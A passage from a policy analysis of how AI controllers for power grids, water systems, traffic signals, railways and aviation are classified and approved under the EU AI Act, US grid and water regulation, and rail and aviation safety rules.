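- reducing the consequences of harm, for example by triggering a safe stop;
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

The draft emphasises direct protection of the infrastructure's physical integrity, so it excludes AI that only informs, supports, organises or optimises. It also excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity and components designed only to prevent non-physical harm or damage caused by third parties.

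Backup systems can also affect the classification. The Commission would consider whether a redundant system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. It does not specify how reliable the backup must be, or whether having one is enough to take the AI out of the high-risk category. On the feeder, a relay that disconnects an inverter based on its own voltage measurement would be a fairly convincing backup. A safety filter that relies on the same meters as the controller would be less convincing, because one broken meter could give both wrong readings.

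### Examples on each side of the line

The Commission gives examples for each kind of infrastructure, some of them surprising.

| Infrastructure | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; detecting heavy loads on weak bridges; live translation between control centre and drivers | Traffic analysis that triggers no change; predictive maintenance |
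| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown; guarding a site's perimeter | Forecasting demand or imbalances; warning of outages; analysing anomalies to improve operation |
| Water | Monitoring pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance of pipelines |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
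| Digital | Controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres | Predicting network load; managing fault reports |

In the traffic examples, a system that monitors traffic and changes the lights is high-risk, while one that analyses the same data without triggering a change is not. If a designated road authority in the EU used Traffic-R1, the language model that sets signals in a Chinese city, that use would be high-risk. Expert approval of the daily timing plan would not alter this, since the Commission holds that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls within Annex III. The translation example is also relevant to combined systems, because it shows that a misunderstanding in language can be a physical danger.

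The electricity examples are harder to reconcile because anomaly detection appears among both the high-risk and the excluded systems. One possible distinction is that the high-risk version supports decisions about critical functions as they arise, while the excluded version provides material for later improvements. But in the excluded version, a human operator also checks anomalies found while the grid is running. The Commission concludes that such a tool merely enriches the operator's decisions, which is largely true of the high-risk version too.

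An outage-warning tool is not high-risk either, although controllers could switch loads in response to its warnings. The Commission reasons that the tool is one precaution among several and that a false warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning largely leaves out missed warnings, which could matter a good deal if staff came to rely on the tool and stopped looking for the same signs themselves.

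Predictive maintenance has a similar problem. Detecting the need for maintenance is one of the six safety functions, yet both maintenance examples fall outside the high-risk category because other safeguards would still work if the tool failed. By this reasoning, a maintenance tool is high-risk only when the infrastructure depends on it.

### Whether the exclusion of optimisation fits the amended Act

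Neither the draft nor the amended Act treats a demand forecast as high-risk if it is used only to save money and separate safety systems are in place. They conflict over an optimiser that has no protective purpose but could do serious harm if it failed. The draft would exclude it because it performs none of the six functions, while Article 6(1b) points towards including it.

The stronger reading is that an optimiser whose failure would be dangerous is high-risk, even if its purpose is to reduce losses. Article 6(1b) provides that systems with dangerous failures "shall qualify as safety components", and it would achieve very little if a provider could avoid it by describing the product differently. The best argument for the Commission's narrower approach is that Annex III covers AI "intended to be used as a safety component", and a provider could say that nobody intends a loss-reducing optimiser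 to be one. The amendment's preamble also supports a narrow category.

The Commission sometimes reasons this way itself. One of its high-risk examples is a traffic control system that communicates with road users and gives some of them priority. A key advantage is better traffic flow, and the Commission classifies the system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could cause crashes or delay ambulances.

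The Commission's exclusion of a system that forecasts grid imbalances, perhaps every 15 minutes, is harder to defend. The Commission accepts that forecast errors could affect grid stability and electricity supply, but excludes the system because it sees no direct link to harm. Article 6(1b) does not require a direct link. Some forecasts may still not be high-risk, since controllers and reserves may absorb an error before anyone is in danger. But the final guidelines need a better reason for the exclusion, preferably one based on what would happen after a bad forecast.

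### Agents and connected systems

The Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if they have a combined purpose or if their joint outputs materially influence a decision. This addresses the risk that a provider might try to avoid high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts that look harmless on their own. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, this treatment extends to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

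For the feeder, the provider should therefore classify the language model and the RL controller together, because the model's morning record sets the controller's goals. The draft refers to influence on "an individual decision", which fits a benefits claim better than a stream of voltage commands. But its rule against splitting up a system applies to all of Annex III, and there is no obvious reason to treat infrastructure differently.

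A component that is separable from a high-risk system can stay outside the high-risk category. Suppose another language model turns the engineers' handwritten maintenance notes into searchable text for the archive, and nothing from the archive reaches the controller. That model would not become high-risk merely because the same company supplied it.

Article 6(3) also exempts systems that fall within Annex III but pose no significant risk of harm. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. A language model that sorts outage notices for an engineer might qualify, but one that sets voltage goals probably would not, because its output materially influences what happens next.

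### Classifying the feeder

The table applies the draft and the amended Act to variations of the feeder example. The grid company is a designated critical entity unless noted otherwise. The results are interpretations of the texts, and no court has ruled on facts like these.

| Facts | Draft guidelines | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| A language model forecasts demand for engineers, and separate systems handle safety | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
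| The controller adjusts inverters to prevent dangerous voltages | High-risk, unless a backup changes the result | High-risk |
| It adjusts them only to cut losses, and independent relays prevent dangerous voltages | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| It adjusts them only to cut losses, with no reliable independent protection | Probably not high-risk | High-risk |
| A learned safety filter blocks commands that could cause dangerous voltages | High-risk | High-risk |
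| The grid company is not a designated critical entity | Not high-risk | Unsettled |

The two loss-cutting controllers differ in the protection around them, not in their software, so a provider needs to know something about its customers' networks to classify such a product properly. The provider could require independent relays in the instructions and rely on that requirement when assessing the effects of a failure. A grid company that ignored the requirement would be using the product outside its intended purpose.

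Adding a learned filter to a low-risk optimiser could make the product high-risk, because a filter that learns from past measurements is probably AI under the Act and its entire purpose is to prevent harm. A conventional filter doing the same job might help to keep the product out of the high-risk category. A fixed rule that compares a predicted voltage with 1.05, for example, is probably not AI, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. This difference in treatment may be sensible, since a learned filter can predict badly in unfamiliar conditions, but it also encourages simpler protection.

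Operators can change a system's classification after buying it, as the grid company could by connecting an advisory tool to the inverters. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The original provider must then hand over documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The grid company should therefore read the terms before connecting the tool.

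### What classification requires

EU law permits high-risk systems, but the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training and test data, prepare technical documentation, and design the system for accuracy, logging and human oversight. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs and monitor the system in use.

The Act also requires the provider to test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, but it sets no figure for voltage violations. A provider could choose a threshold based on a yearly average, so an authority reviewing the documentation would need to check both whether the system met the threshold and what violations could occur on the worst day without breaching it.

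The provider and the company that supplies the upstream model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the supplier will give so that the provider can comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

Providers of high-risk infrastructure systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in which the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the full amended text, confirms that Article 43(2) requires "internal control", with no outside body, for systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. The provider then signs a declaration that the system complies, keeps the declaration for ten years and applies the CE marking. A grid company that develops its own controller and puts it into service under its own name would be the provider and would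 carry out this assessment.

Self-assessment is quicker and is done by the people who know the system best. But under the AI Act alone, nobody independent has to check the feeder's controller before it starts to operate. The Commission can require outside assessment in future under Article 43(6), taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether enough outside assessors are available. If the AI is also part of a regulated product, the provider must use the assessment procedure in that product's own law, which may already involve an outside body.

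The amendment lists codes for the technologies that an outside assessment body may be competent to examine. Systems that learn from their environment have one code, generative AI has another, and agentic AI falls under a third for "emerging" technologies. An assessor of a combined system such as the feeder might need competence in all three. For now the codes do not affect the feeder, because its provider carries out the assessment itself.

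Article 46 lets a national authority 
allow a high-risk system to operate for a limited period before its assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons, including the protection of key infrastructure. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's technical requirements. A grid company might seek this permission after storm damage, for example, if the new controller could keep a weakened network running.

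Several public safeguards do not apply to infrastructure, or apply in a weaker form:

- **Registration.** Article 49(1) keeps high-risk infrastructure systems out of the EU database. Article 49(5), which the amendment left unchanged, requires registration at national level instead.
- **Fundamental-rights assessment.** Public bodies and private providers of public services must normally assess how a high-risk system may affect people's rights before using it. Article 27 exempts infrastructure systems.
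- **Explanation.** Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but not where the system falls under point 2. The amendment did not change this article either.

Infrastructure may warrant different treatment because a public list of the AI that protects a power grid could help an attacker, and because a voltage command, unlike a refusal of benefits, is not a decision about a particular person. But a controller can repeatedly give the worst voltage to the same street, and residents would have no right under Article 86 to learn why. A confidential register also makes it harder for researchers and journalists to find out where such systems operate.

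A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasons and register the system in the EU database, and Article 49(2) makes no exception for infrastructure. Read literally, the registration rules put a harmless tool that uses the exemption in the EU database but leave out a high-risk grid controller. A provider that decides its product was never a safety component does not have to register it at all. An authority could easily overlook these unregistered products, some of which their providers may have classified wrongly.

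### When the rules apply

The high-risk requirements for infrastructure systems under Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI that is high-risk under the product rules in Article 6(1), the requirements apply from 2 August 2028. A provider of the feeder's controller can prepare now, but the Act does not yet require it to complete the high-risk assessment.

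The high-risk rules do not apply to a model if a provider lawfully puts its first unit into service before 2 December 2027, unless the model's design changes significantly on or after that date. According to the amendment's preamble, the exemption also covers later units of the same type. A company could install its first controller in November 2027 and keep selling identical ones for years without an assessment under the Act.

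Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if their design has not changed. A city's existing traffic controller would have to meet that deadline, but a private grid company's existing voltage controller would not. It is less clear whether state-owned grid companies count as public authorities for this purpose, and they may dispute it. Other existing systems are exempt only while their design stays substantially the same, which could be a short time for a product built on a language model that its supplier replaces every few months.

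## Who approves AI control of electricity and water networks

In the United States, the grid company's own engineers decide whether the AI in the feeder's controller is fit for use, and normally nobody outside the company has to approve it. National reliability standards apply to the high-voltage grid and mostly don't cover local lines. State commissions review the company's spending and quality of service. Any of these regulators might delay or change the project for reasons within its remit, but the controller could meet all their requirements without anyone outside the company examining the learned policy.

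### The grid company's own decision

The project would begin as an engineering proposal. Planners would compare the controller with simpler equipment, such as a conventional voltage regulator, and test it in simulation. A sensible next step is to give the controller live readings without connecting it to the inverters, so that engineers can compare its proposals with the actions of the existing controls. Staff might then approve each command for a few days before letting the controller act without approval, subject to its safety filter. No federal rule prescribes this sequence for a local line, so a company could skip a stage to save time.

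The company also needs the right to command the inverters, many of which belong to customers. Interconnection rules, the terms on which customers connect solar panels to the network, determine who may change an inverter's settings. An older agreement may fix those settings at installation and not allow for a new command every five minutes. The project would then need new terms, which many companies would have to ask the state commission to approve.

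The quality of the internal decision depends on who makes it. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a group of industrial-control suppliers, describes utilities that rely on traditional risk committees and lack people with a deep understanding of generative AI. Such a committee might review the controller's average violation rate but not its performance on its worst day.

Advisory tools are easier to approve because staff can ignore their advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning in real-time operations as a way to give human operators insights and recommendations. The feeder's controller would need a stricter review.

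### Where bulk-grid standards stop

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards for the bulk grid, and FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024) explains that FERC reviews and approves NERC's standards, and that either body can enforce them. FERC can also send a standard back or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it does not draft standards itself.

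The same section of the Act excludes facilities used in local distribution. The main dividing line between these and the bulk grid is 100 kilovolts (kV), and local feeders typically run at 4 to 35 kV. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security consultancy, most solar, wind and battery plants count as part of the bulk grid if they total more than 75 megavolt-amperes at a common connection point of 100 kV or above. It would take more than 750 inverters of 100 kilovolt-amperes each to exceed that total, and inverters scattered across local lines would still lack the common high-voltage connection.

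There are exceptions. NERC's security standards can cover a local company's automatic load-shedding system if the system can disconnect 300 megawatts or more under common control. They can also cover feeder software that shares a protected network with transmission controls.

There may be a gap in oversight where one supplier controls equipment for many companies. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* (2026) describes two arrangements, found by FERC's auditors in 2026, in which a parent company or contractor ran power plants for several operators from a single control centre. Together the plants met the criteria for "medium impact", the middle of NERC's three security tiers, but each operator had rated its own systems low. Control could be similarly concentrated on local lines if one company ran voltage controllers for fifty utilities. A faulty update could then disturb all fifty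 networks at once, but no NERC standard would require anyone to assess the controllers' combined impact.

Even above 100 kV, NERC's standards include no separate approval for AI. NERC requires grid companies to staff certain real-time control-room positions with certified operators, but it has no certificate for software. A transmission company could install a learned controller if certified staff stayed in those positions and the company still met the standards on voltage, operating limits and security. These rules apply to the service and the software around it, whether or not that software is AI.

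### What NERC, FERC and the Energy Department have done about AI

NERC's main advice on AI in real-time system operations is a white paper from November 2024. It recommends using AI to support trained operators, who remain responsible for decisions, and highlights data quality, security and the danger that staff will trust a tool too readily. The advice is sound for a control room, but it is not a standard, so NERC cannot penalise a company for ignoring it. It also offers little guidance on controllers that act without an operator.

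The mandatory rules that followed concern AI mainly as a consumer of electricity. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). By mid-October the draft covered computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kV or above, and needed only the approval of NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). A data centre that runs the feeder's language model might therefore have to meet a reliability standard written with AI in mind, while the controller that the model directs would not.

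NERC took about four months to get from FERC's order to a filing, so the lack of a standard for AI controllers has more to do with priorities than with procedure. FERC may reasonably think data centres are more urgent, because they already exist in large numbers and few controllers that combine language models with reinforcement learning do. A similar order for these controllers could cover only the bulk grid, not distribution feeders.

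In October 2026, FERC's staff published lessons from that year's security audits. They reported that AI tools, which they called "super intelligence" tools, were increasingly embedded in networks that NERC's security standards protect, and gave ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples. According to Ampyx Cyber, companies generally had the tools under control but differed in how they managed the tools' access. The auditors tied their findings to existing requirements on who may access protected systems and information. Those requirements help keep a chatbot away from grid diagrams, but they do not test whether an AI controller with proper access will make good decisions.

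The audit report created no new standard. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) states on its opening pages that reports in this series do not bind the Commission. The binding change of 2026 was a final rule in the Federal Register (2026), in which FERC approved stronger security protections for low-impact systems on the bulk grid. These protections apply to an AI controller on such a system as they do to any other software.

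The Energy Department has acted mostly as a user and promoter of AI. Its officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, as reported in Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). The department coordinates risk management for the energy sector, but it has no general power to license a grid company's control software.

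The president's June 2026 order on AI did not create such a licence either. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises its main parts as AI cybersecurity, a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, and enforcement against cybercrime. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) reports that the order asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release. The feeder's upstream model might go through that assessment, but a general check for dangerous capabilities would reveal very little about whether the model can correctly copy a hospital's voltage ceiling into the morning's record.

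A second order followed on 29 September, together with an accord between the government and AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented the administration's approach as working with the companies instead of regulating them. In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated programme that includes modernising federal systems. A grid company that wanted permission to switch on its controller would still have to start with its own engineers and its state commission.

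### State commissions

State utility commissions have the most direct authority over local lines, although their powers vary and they mainly regulate investor-owned companies. City councils or elected boards usually oversee municipal utilities and cooperatives, so different kinds of bodies may oversee the same controller in two neighbouring towns.

A commission typically reviews the controller as an expense. It may review a grid-modernisation plan in advance or examine the spending later, and it can refuse to let the company recover the cost from customers. It can also ask whether the controller does the job better than cheaper equipment, and attach conditions such as a pilot on a few feeders. A company that pays for the software from an existing budget may face no specific review before putting it into use.

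Commissions also set or enforce rules on service quality. Many use a national standard that normally keeps the voltage supplied to customers within 5 per cent of its nominal value, which is the source of limits like the feeder's 1.05. If customers keep receiving higher voltages, a commission can order the company to correct the problem, whatever caused it. This gives the company a strong reason to test the controller, but the order comes after customers have already received the high voltages.

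Some commissions have begun to ask utilities about their use of AI. In September 2026, New York's commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations, how humans oversee each one, and their policies on testing and override. A member of its staff called this "step zero", according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026). Arizona's commission opened a similar inquiry in March, which includes plant operations and distribution systems. Both commissions are collecting information, and neither requires utilities to get its approval before switching on an AI system. The New York filings could change that, because the commission can use them to find where AI controllers operate and decide which to examine more closely.

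### Great Britain, the European Union and China

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance specifically on AI in May 2025. Ofgem asks energy companies to use AI in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, with precautions in proportion to the risk. The guidance explains good practice under existing duties and does not create a new licence for AI systems. A British network company would therefore approve the feeder's controller itself, much as an American one would, but with clearer advice from its regulator on how to decide carefully.

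Ofgem has also sought views on an AI technical sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies could test systems away from the live network. This could help smaller companies that lack a good simulator. The sandbox would need realistic local conditions to be useful. For example, British rules allow a nominal 230-volt supply to range from about 216 volts to 253 volts, which is 10 per cent above nominal, so a filter set at the American feeder's limit of 1.05 times nominal would block many actions that are legal in Britain.

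In the EU, the company that runs the local network chooses how to control it. National energy regulators oversee that company and set or approve its network charges, or the method for calculating them, but they do not usually certify individual control programs. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to infrastructure, the provider of a high-risk controller will also have to assess it, and a market surveillance authority, which may be a different body from the energy regulator, will be able to investigate it. The energy regulator's decision on whether customers should pay for the controller is separate from any finding about its safety.

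China has concentrated on getting AI into use. A policy issued by its National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration in September 2025 calls for more than five specialised large models in deep use by 2027, across industries including power grids, generation, coal, and oil and gas. It also calls for at least ten demonstration projects that others can copy. These targets encourage grid companies to build AI systems but do not establish who may reject one. Researchers at China Southern Power Grid's institute want AI agents kept from making independent grid decisions, a limit that deployment targets cannot set.

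### Water

A water company might use a similar combined system to schedule pumps or adjust chemical doses at a treatment plant. Bad pump control can burst a pipe or leave a district without pressure, while a bad dose can make the water unsafe to drink before anyone notices a change in taste.

In the United States, the state drinking-water agency is best placed to refuse an AI controller for a water system. The Environmental Protection Agency sets national limits on contaminants, and nearly every state enforces them under its own programme. State agencies commonly review plans for new or substantially altered treatment plants and certify the people who run them. If an agency had doubts about an AI controller for chemical dosing, it could refuse to approve the alteration to the plant. But it might never see a software change to an existing pump schedule.

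Some states already have a suitable test, although it concerns automation in general. The *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, maintained by a group of ten states around the Great Lakes and upper Mississippi, include a policy on automated and unattended surface-water plants. It calls for an engineering report to the reviewing authority that identifies the critical features the system will monitor and control, the alarms, and the means of shutting the plant down. Reviewers could apply this policy to a learned controller without deciding whether it counts as AI. They would need to add questions about training data and unfamiliar conditions, such as a flood that makes the river muddier than at any time in the controller's records.

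Federal authority over water systems' software is weaker. Systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess risks to their facilities, including their electronic and automated systems, and certify to the EPA that they have done so, but they do not need the EPA's permission to install a controller. In 2023 the EPA tried to make states include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems, then withdrew the policy after several states and water associations challenged it in court. Requiring federal approval of AI in waterworks would probably need a clearer legal basis.

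State utility commissions also oversee some private water companies, which is why the New York order and the Arizona inquiry include water. But many American water systems belong to cities, and these are often outside the commissions' control. In England and Wales, the Drinking Water Inspectorate oversees water quality, while Ofwat controls what companies may charge. Neither regulator runs a general licensing scheme for AI controllers.

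### A bright line for industrial control

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* calls for regulators to set a fixed limit. The briefing came from a group that met under the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for control engineers, and supported research by Tim Roxey, a former security chief at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Participants came from suppliers such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, and from NERC itself. The briefing is not an official ISA position and has no legal force.

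The suppliers' proposal separates generative AI, which includes language models, from other machine learning. Generative AI could advise on the most critical systems, but a human "command broker" would make the final decision. Other machine learning could act without approval, even in safety systems, because the suppliers consider it deterministic (the same input gives the same output) and properly testable.

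| System under control | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest criticality, such as high-impact grid systems and nuclear safety systems | Guides the operator; no action alone | May act alone |
| Medium criticality | Proposes actions; the operator decides | May act alone |
| Lowest criticality | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The suppliers draw the line between the top two rows, but their rules for generative AI are nearly the same in both because a person makes the decision in each case. A regulator that adopted the proposal would have to decide whether the ban covers medium-critical systems.

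One advantage of a simple prohibition is that an inspector can fairly easily check whether a language model is able to send commands without a person's approval, whereas people can argue over whether its testing was "adequate". A prohibition also guards against gradual loosening. The briefing describes a fictional control room in which operators find an AI tool helpful, come to depend on it, and eventually let it operate the grid's breakers because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes than they do. A regulator who considered each step separately might approve them all.

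Suppliers also have a commercial interest in the rule. They report that utilities hesitate to invest while regulators give no guidance, and with a clear limit, suppliers would know what they can sell. This interest does not make the proposal wrong, and it could lead suppliers to build the limit into their products. Sector rules generally bind utilities and not their suppliers, but the same suppliers sell to many industries, so a built-in limit would also protect a small water company or a local feeder that no NERC standard covers.

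Critics can fairly object that the rule would bar useful automation, though how much depends on the system's design. On the feeder, an engineer could approve the language model's morning record in a few minutes, and the RL controller could then act alone all day. A single language model that both reasons and acts, as Traffic-R1 does on roads, could not work this way if it had to change settings every few seconds. The rule would be most limiting in an emergency, when plans go out of date quickly and staff have the least time to read new ones.

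The technical basis for distinguishing between language models and RL controllers is also weaker than it looks. Engineers can make a language model's answers much more repeatable, and an RL policy that always responds the same way to the same readings may repeat the same mistake. The proposal would let learned controllers like Malik's unfiltered policy act alone, and that policy failed quickly after the loss of a transmission line. Repeatability makes a fault easier to reproduce in a test, but only if the test includes the conditions that cause it.

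In one of the suppliers' own scenarios, a conventional machine-learning forecasting program overestimates how much power a feeder can supply to an electric-vehicle charging station. An AI assistant passes on its advice, a human operator accepts it, and the feeder overloads and disconnects. The human command broker is present throughout but does not prevent the failure. The fictional investigators conclude that software checks against live grid readings could have prevented it.

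The history in the briefing suggests a better limit. When engineers could no longer fully verify the software in certain very high-impact control systems, they added a simpler logic device that they could test completely and that kept the software within set bounds. A regulator could require the same of any learned controller, generative or not, and reserve the outright ban for critical systems where nobody can build such a device. On the feeder, relays with their own voltage sensors could do this job, provided that neither the language model nor the RL controller could change the relays' settings.

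## Who approves AI in road, rail and air transport

A city can usually let AI control its traffic lights without outside approval. A railway in the EU must have an independent body assess any significant change that affects safety, and an aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate from a public authority. Great Britain is building a system for driverless vehicles in which the government will approve the vehicle, the company responsible for its driving and, where nobody on board is in charge, the company that oversees the journey. This system will require the most separate approvals, though aviation probably still has the most thorough technical scrutiny.

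### Traffic signals

The road authority, typically a city or county, chooses the supplier, tests the system and switches it on. The supplier provides whatever evidence the authority asks for in its tender, such as a simulation of the authority's own junctions and a supervised trial. The system needs no permit from an outside body, so the supplier can change the model without having to renew one. The authority can instead use the contract to require notice of each new version and a repeat of the trial before accepting it.

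National rules on traffic signals mostly concern the equipment and what drivers see. An American city needs the Federal Highway Administration's permission to experiment with an unfamiliar signal display, but normally not to change the software that decides when an ordinary light turns green. Florida is stricter because its transportation department must review and approve the design of any remotely computer-controlled signal system that affects traffic on state roads. Legislators wrote that rule for computers in general, so it would already cover a language model.

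Light scrutiny of AI in traffic signals is easier to defend because the AI rarely has final control over the lights. It requests the next green, and a conventional controller enforces the minimum green time, the amber and the time pedestrians need to finish crossing. In American signal cabinets, a separate monitor also checks the lamp circuits and switches the junction to flashing lights if conflicting directions get a green at the same time. A bad decision by the AI therefore normally causes delay rather than a collision. It can still be dangerous if a queue backs up onto a motorway or traps an ambulance, or if pedestrians get tired of waiting and cross on red.

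Few live trials of combined systems have led to published measurements. The clearest example is the comparison of Traffic-R1 with manual control in China. The British company VivaCity began using RL without a language model at junctions in Greater Manchester in 2020.

Surtrac, a simpler system, calculates signal schedules without RL or a language model. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested it at nine intersections in Pittsburgh in 2012 and reported travel times about 25 per cent shorter and waiting times about 40 per cent shorter than under the previous timing plans. Traffic-R1's results measure different things against different baselines, so these figures do not show that Surtrac is better. A city choosing between the two approaches would learn more by alternating a learned controller with a well-tuned adaptive one on the same streets and recording the longest waits as well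 as the average.

Success in one city is also weak evidence that a system will work in another. *DGLight* (2026), which uses RL to adapt a language model to control signals at several intersections, notes that learned policies often perform worse in cities or conditions they were not trained on. Each road authority therefore needs its own trial, although a small authority may lack the staff to design one and may have no regulator asking for it. In the EU, the AI Act will also require providers to carry out their own conformity assessment of signal-control systems that count as high-risk, such as the Commission's traffic-light example.

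### Railways

EU rail law makes the companies that run the trains and the tracks responsible for safety. Each must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. A public authority examines these procedures before issuing a safety certificate to a train company or a safety authorisation to a track company, and both need renewal at least every five years. These documents cover the organisation's ability to manage risk and do not list every program it may use.

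A track company could use a learned policy to decide which train waits when another runs late. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes growing interest in using RL to reschedule trains, although its examples run in a simulator called Flatland. The paper also mentions an automatic dispatching assistant at Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, as part of wider efforts to use machine learning for faster and better routing.

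The company would first have to decide whether the change is significant under the EU's common safety method for risk assessment, Regulation 402/2013. For a change that affects safety, it considers:

- the consequences of a failure;
- how novel the change is;
- how complex it is;
- whether staff can monitor it in use;
- whether they can reverse it;
- how it adds to other recent changes.

A learned policy is novel and hard to inspect, which suggests that the change is significant. The company could argue otherwise because dispatchers watch every proposal and can return to manual working within minutes. If it concludes that the change is not significant, it must record its reasons but does not need an independent assessment under this method.

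For a significant change, the company defines the system, lists the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable. It can do this by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that is already acceptable, or estimating the risk explicitly. The first two routes are difficult for a learned policy. The long-established rail software standard EN 50128 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety-related software and has no method for approving a learned dispatcher. Comparison is weak because two policies trained on different timetables may respond differently to the same delay.

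That leaves explicit estimation, for which the regulation sets severe targets. Where the failure of a technical function could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the target is no more than one failure per billion operating hours. Testing alone cannot realistically demonstrate this. If a program runs for T hours without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is approximately:

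λ = 3 / T

To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails no more than once in a billion hours, testers would need to run it for three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand simulators running a thousand times faster than real time could finish in 125 days, but they would test the policy only in the simulated world. The result would apply to real operation only if the simulated delays and breakdowns resembled real ones.

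Engineers can avoid the problem by keeping the learned policy away from functions that prevent collisions. Railway interlocking blocks conflicting routes, whatever order of trains a dispatcher or program requests, so with conventional interlocking a bad schedule would mainly cause delay. The hazard list would still need to include trains held in hot tunnels and crowds on narrow platforms, which interlocking does not prevent.

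An independent assessment body then checks the company's work and writes a report. The company appoints this body, which must be accredited or officially recognised and may be part of the company if it is sufficiently independent. The company decides how to act on the report and may disagree with a finding if it documents why. It also signs the declaration that the risks are under control. A national or EU authority sees the report only if the change also needs public authorisation. A new type of train needs this authorisation, but software that only reorders trains normally would not.

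This method can handle a learned policy reasonably well if the assessor understands reinforcement learning. An assessor who knows only interlocking might check the hazard list thoroughly but accept the training simulator without asking which disruptions it left out. The rule on accumulated changes is particularly useful for learned systems. A company that retrains its dispatching system every month may find each update insignificant, but it has to consider the latest one together with all earlier safety-related changes that no independent assessor has reviewed, which could include a year of retraining.

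The AI Act's list of high-risk infrastructure uses includes road traffic but not rail traffic, so a train-dispatching program would not qualify as high-risk through that list. For AI safety components in products under EU rail law, Article 106 requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rail rules. Until it does so, these components will be assessed mainly under the common safety method.

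### Aviation and air-traffic control

Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared decisions in electricity, rail and air traffic and found that those in rail and air traffic were the most alike. The approval systems differ more than the decisions do. When a European air-traffic service changes its equipment, software, procedures or staffing, it assesses the safety of the change, and a public authority's approval covers the change as a whole. A manufacturer that wants to put new software in an aircraft must show a certification authority that the software does its job and that any failure has acceptable consequences.

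The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules specifically for AI. Its main proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, appeared in November 2025. The AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft and air-traffic equipment to aviation law, and EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal will fit the first one's general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

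EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 AI helps people, who make the decisions and carry them out. Level 2 AI may select and carry out actions itself while a person supervises everything and can override it. Level 3 AI has full authority, with a person monitoring from a distance or not involved at all. NPA 2025-07 covers the first two levels. A tool that suggests a new heading to an air-traffic controller would be Level 1, and one that sends the heading to the aircraft under the controller's supervision would be Level 2.

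The proposal is also limited to supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, reinforcement learning, generative AI and hybrid systems will follow later. A combined system therefore falls outside the proposal because of both its language model and its reinforcement learning. This is not a ban, but a company that wanted approval would have to agree with the authority, project by project, on what evidence is sufficient.

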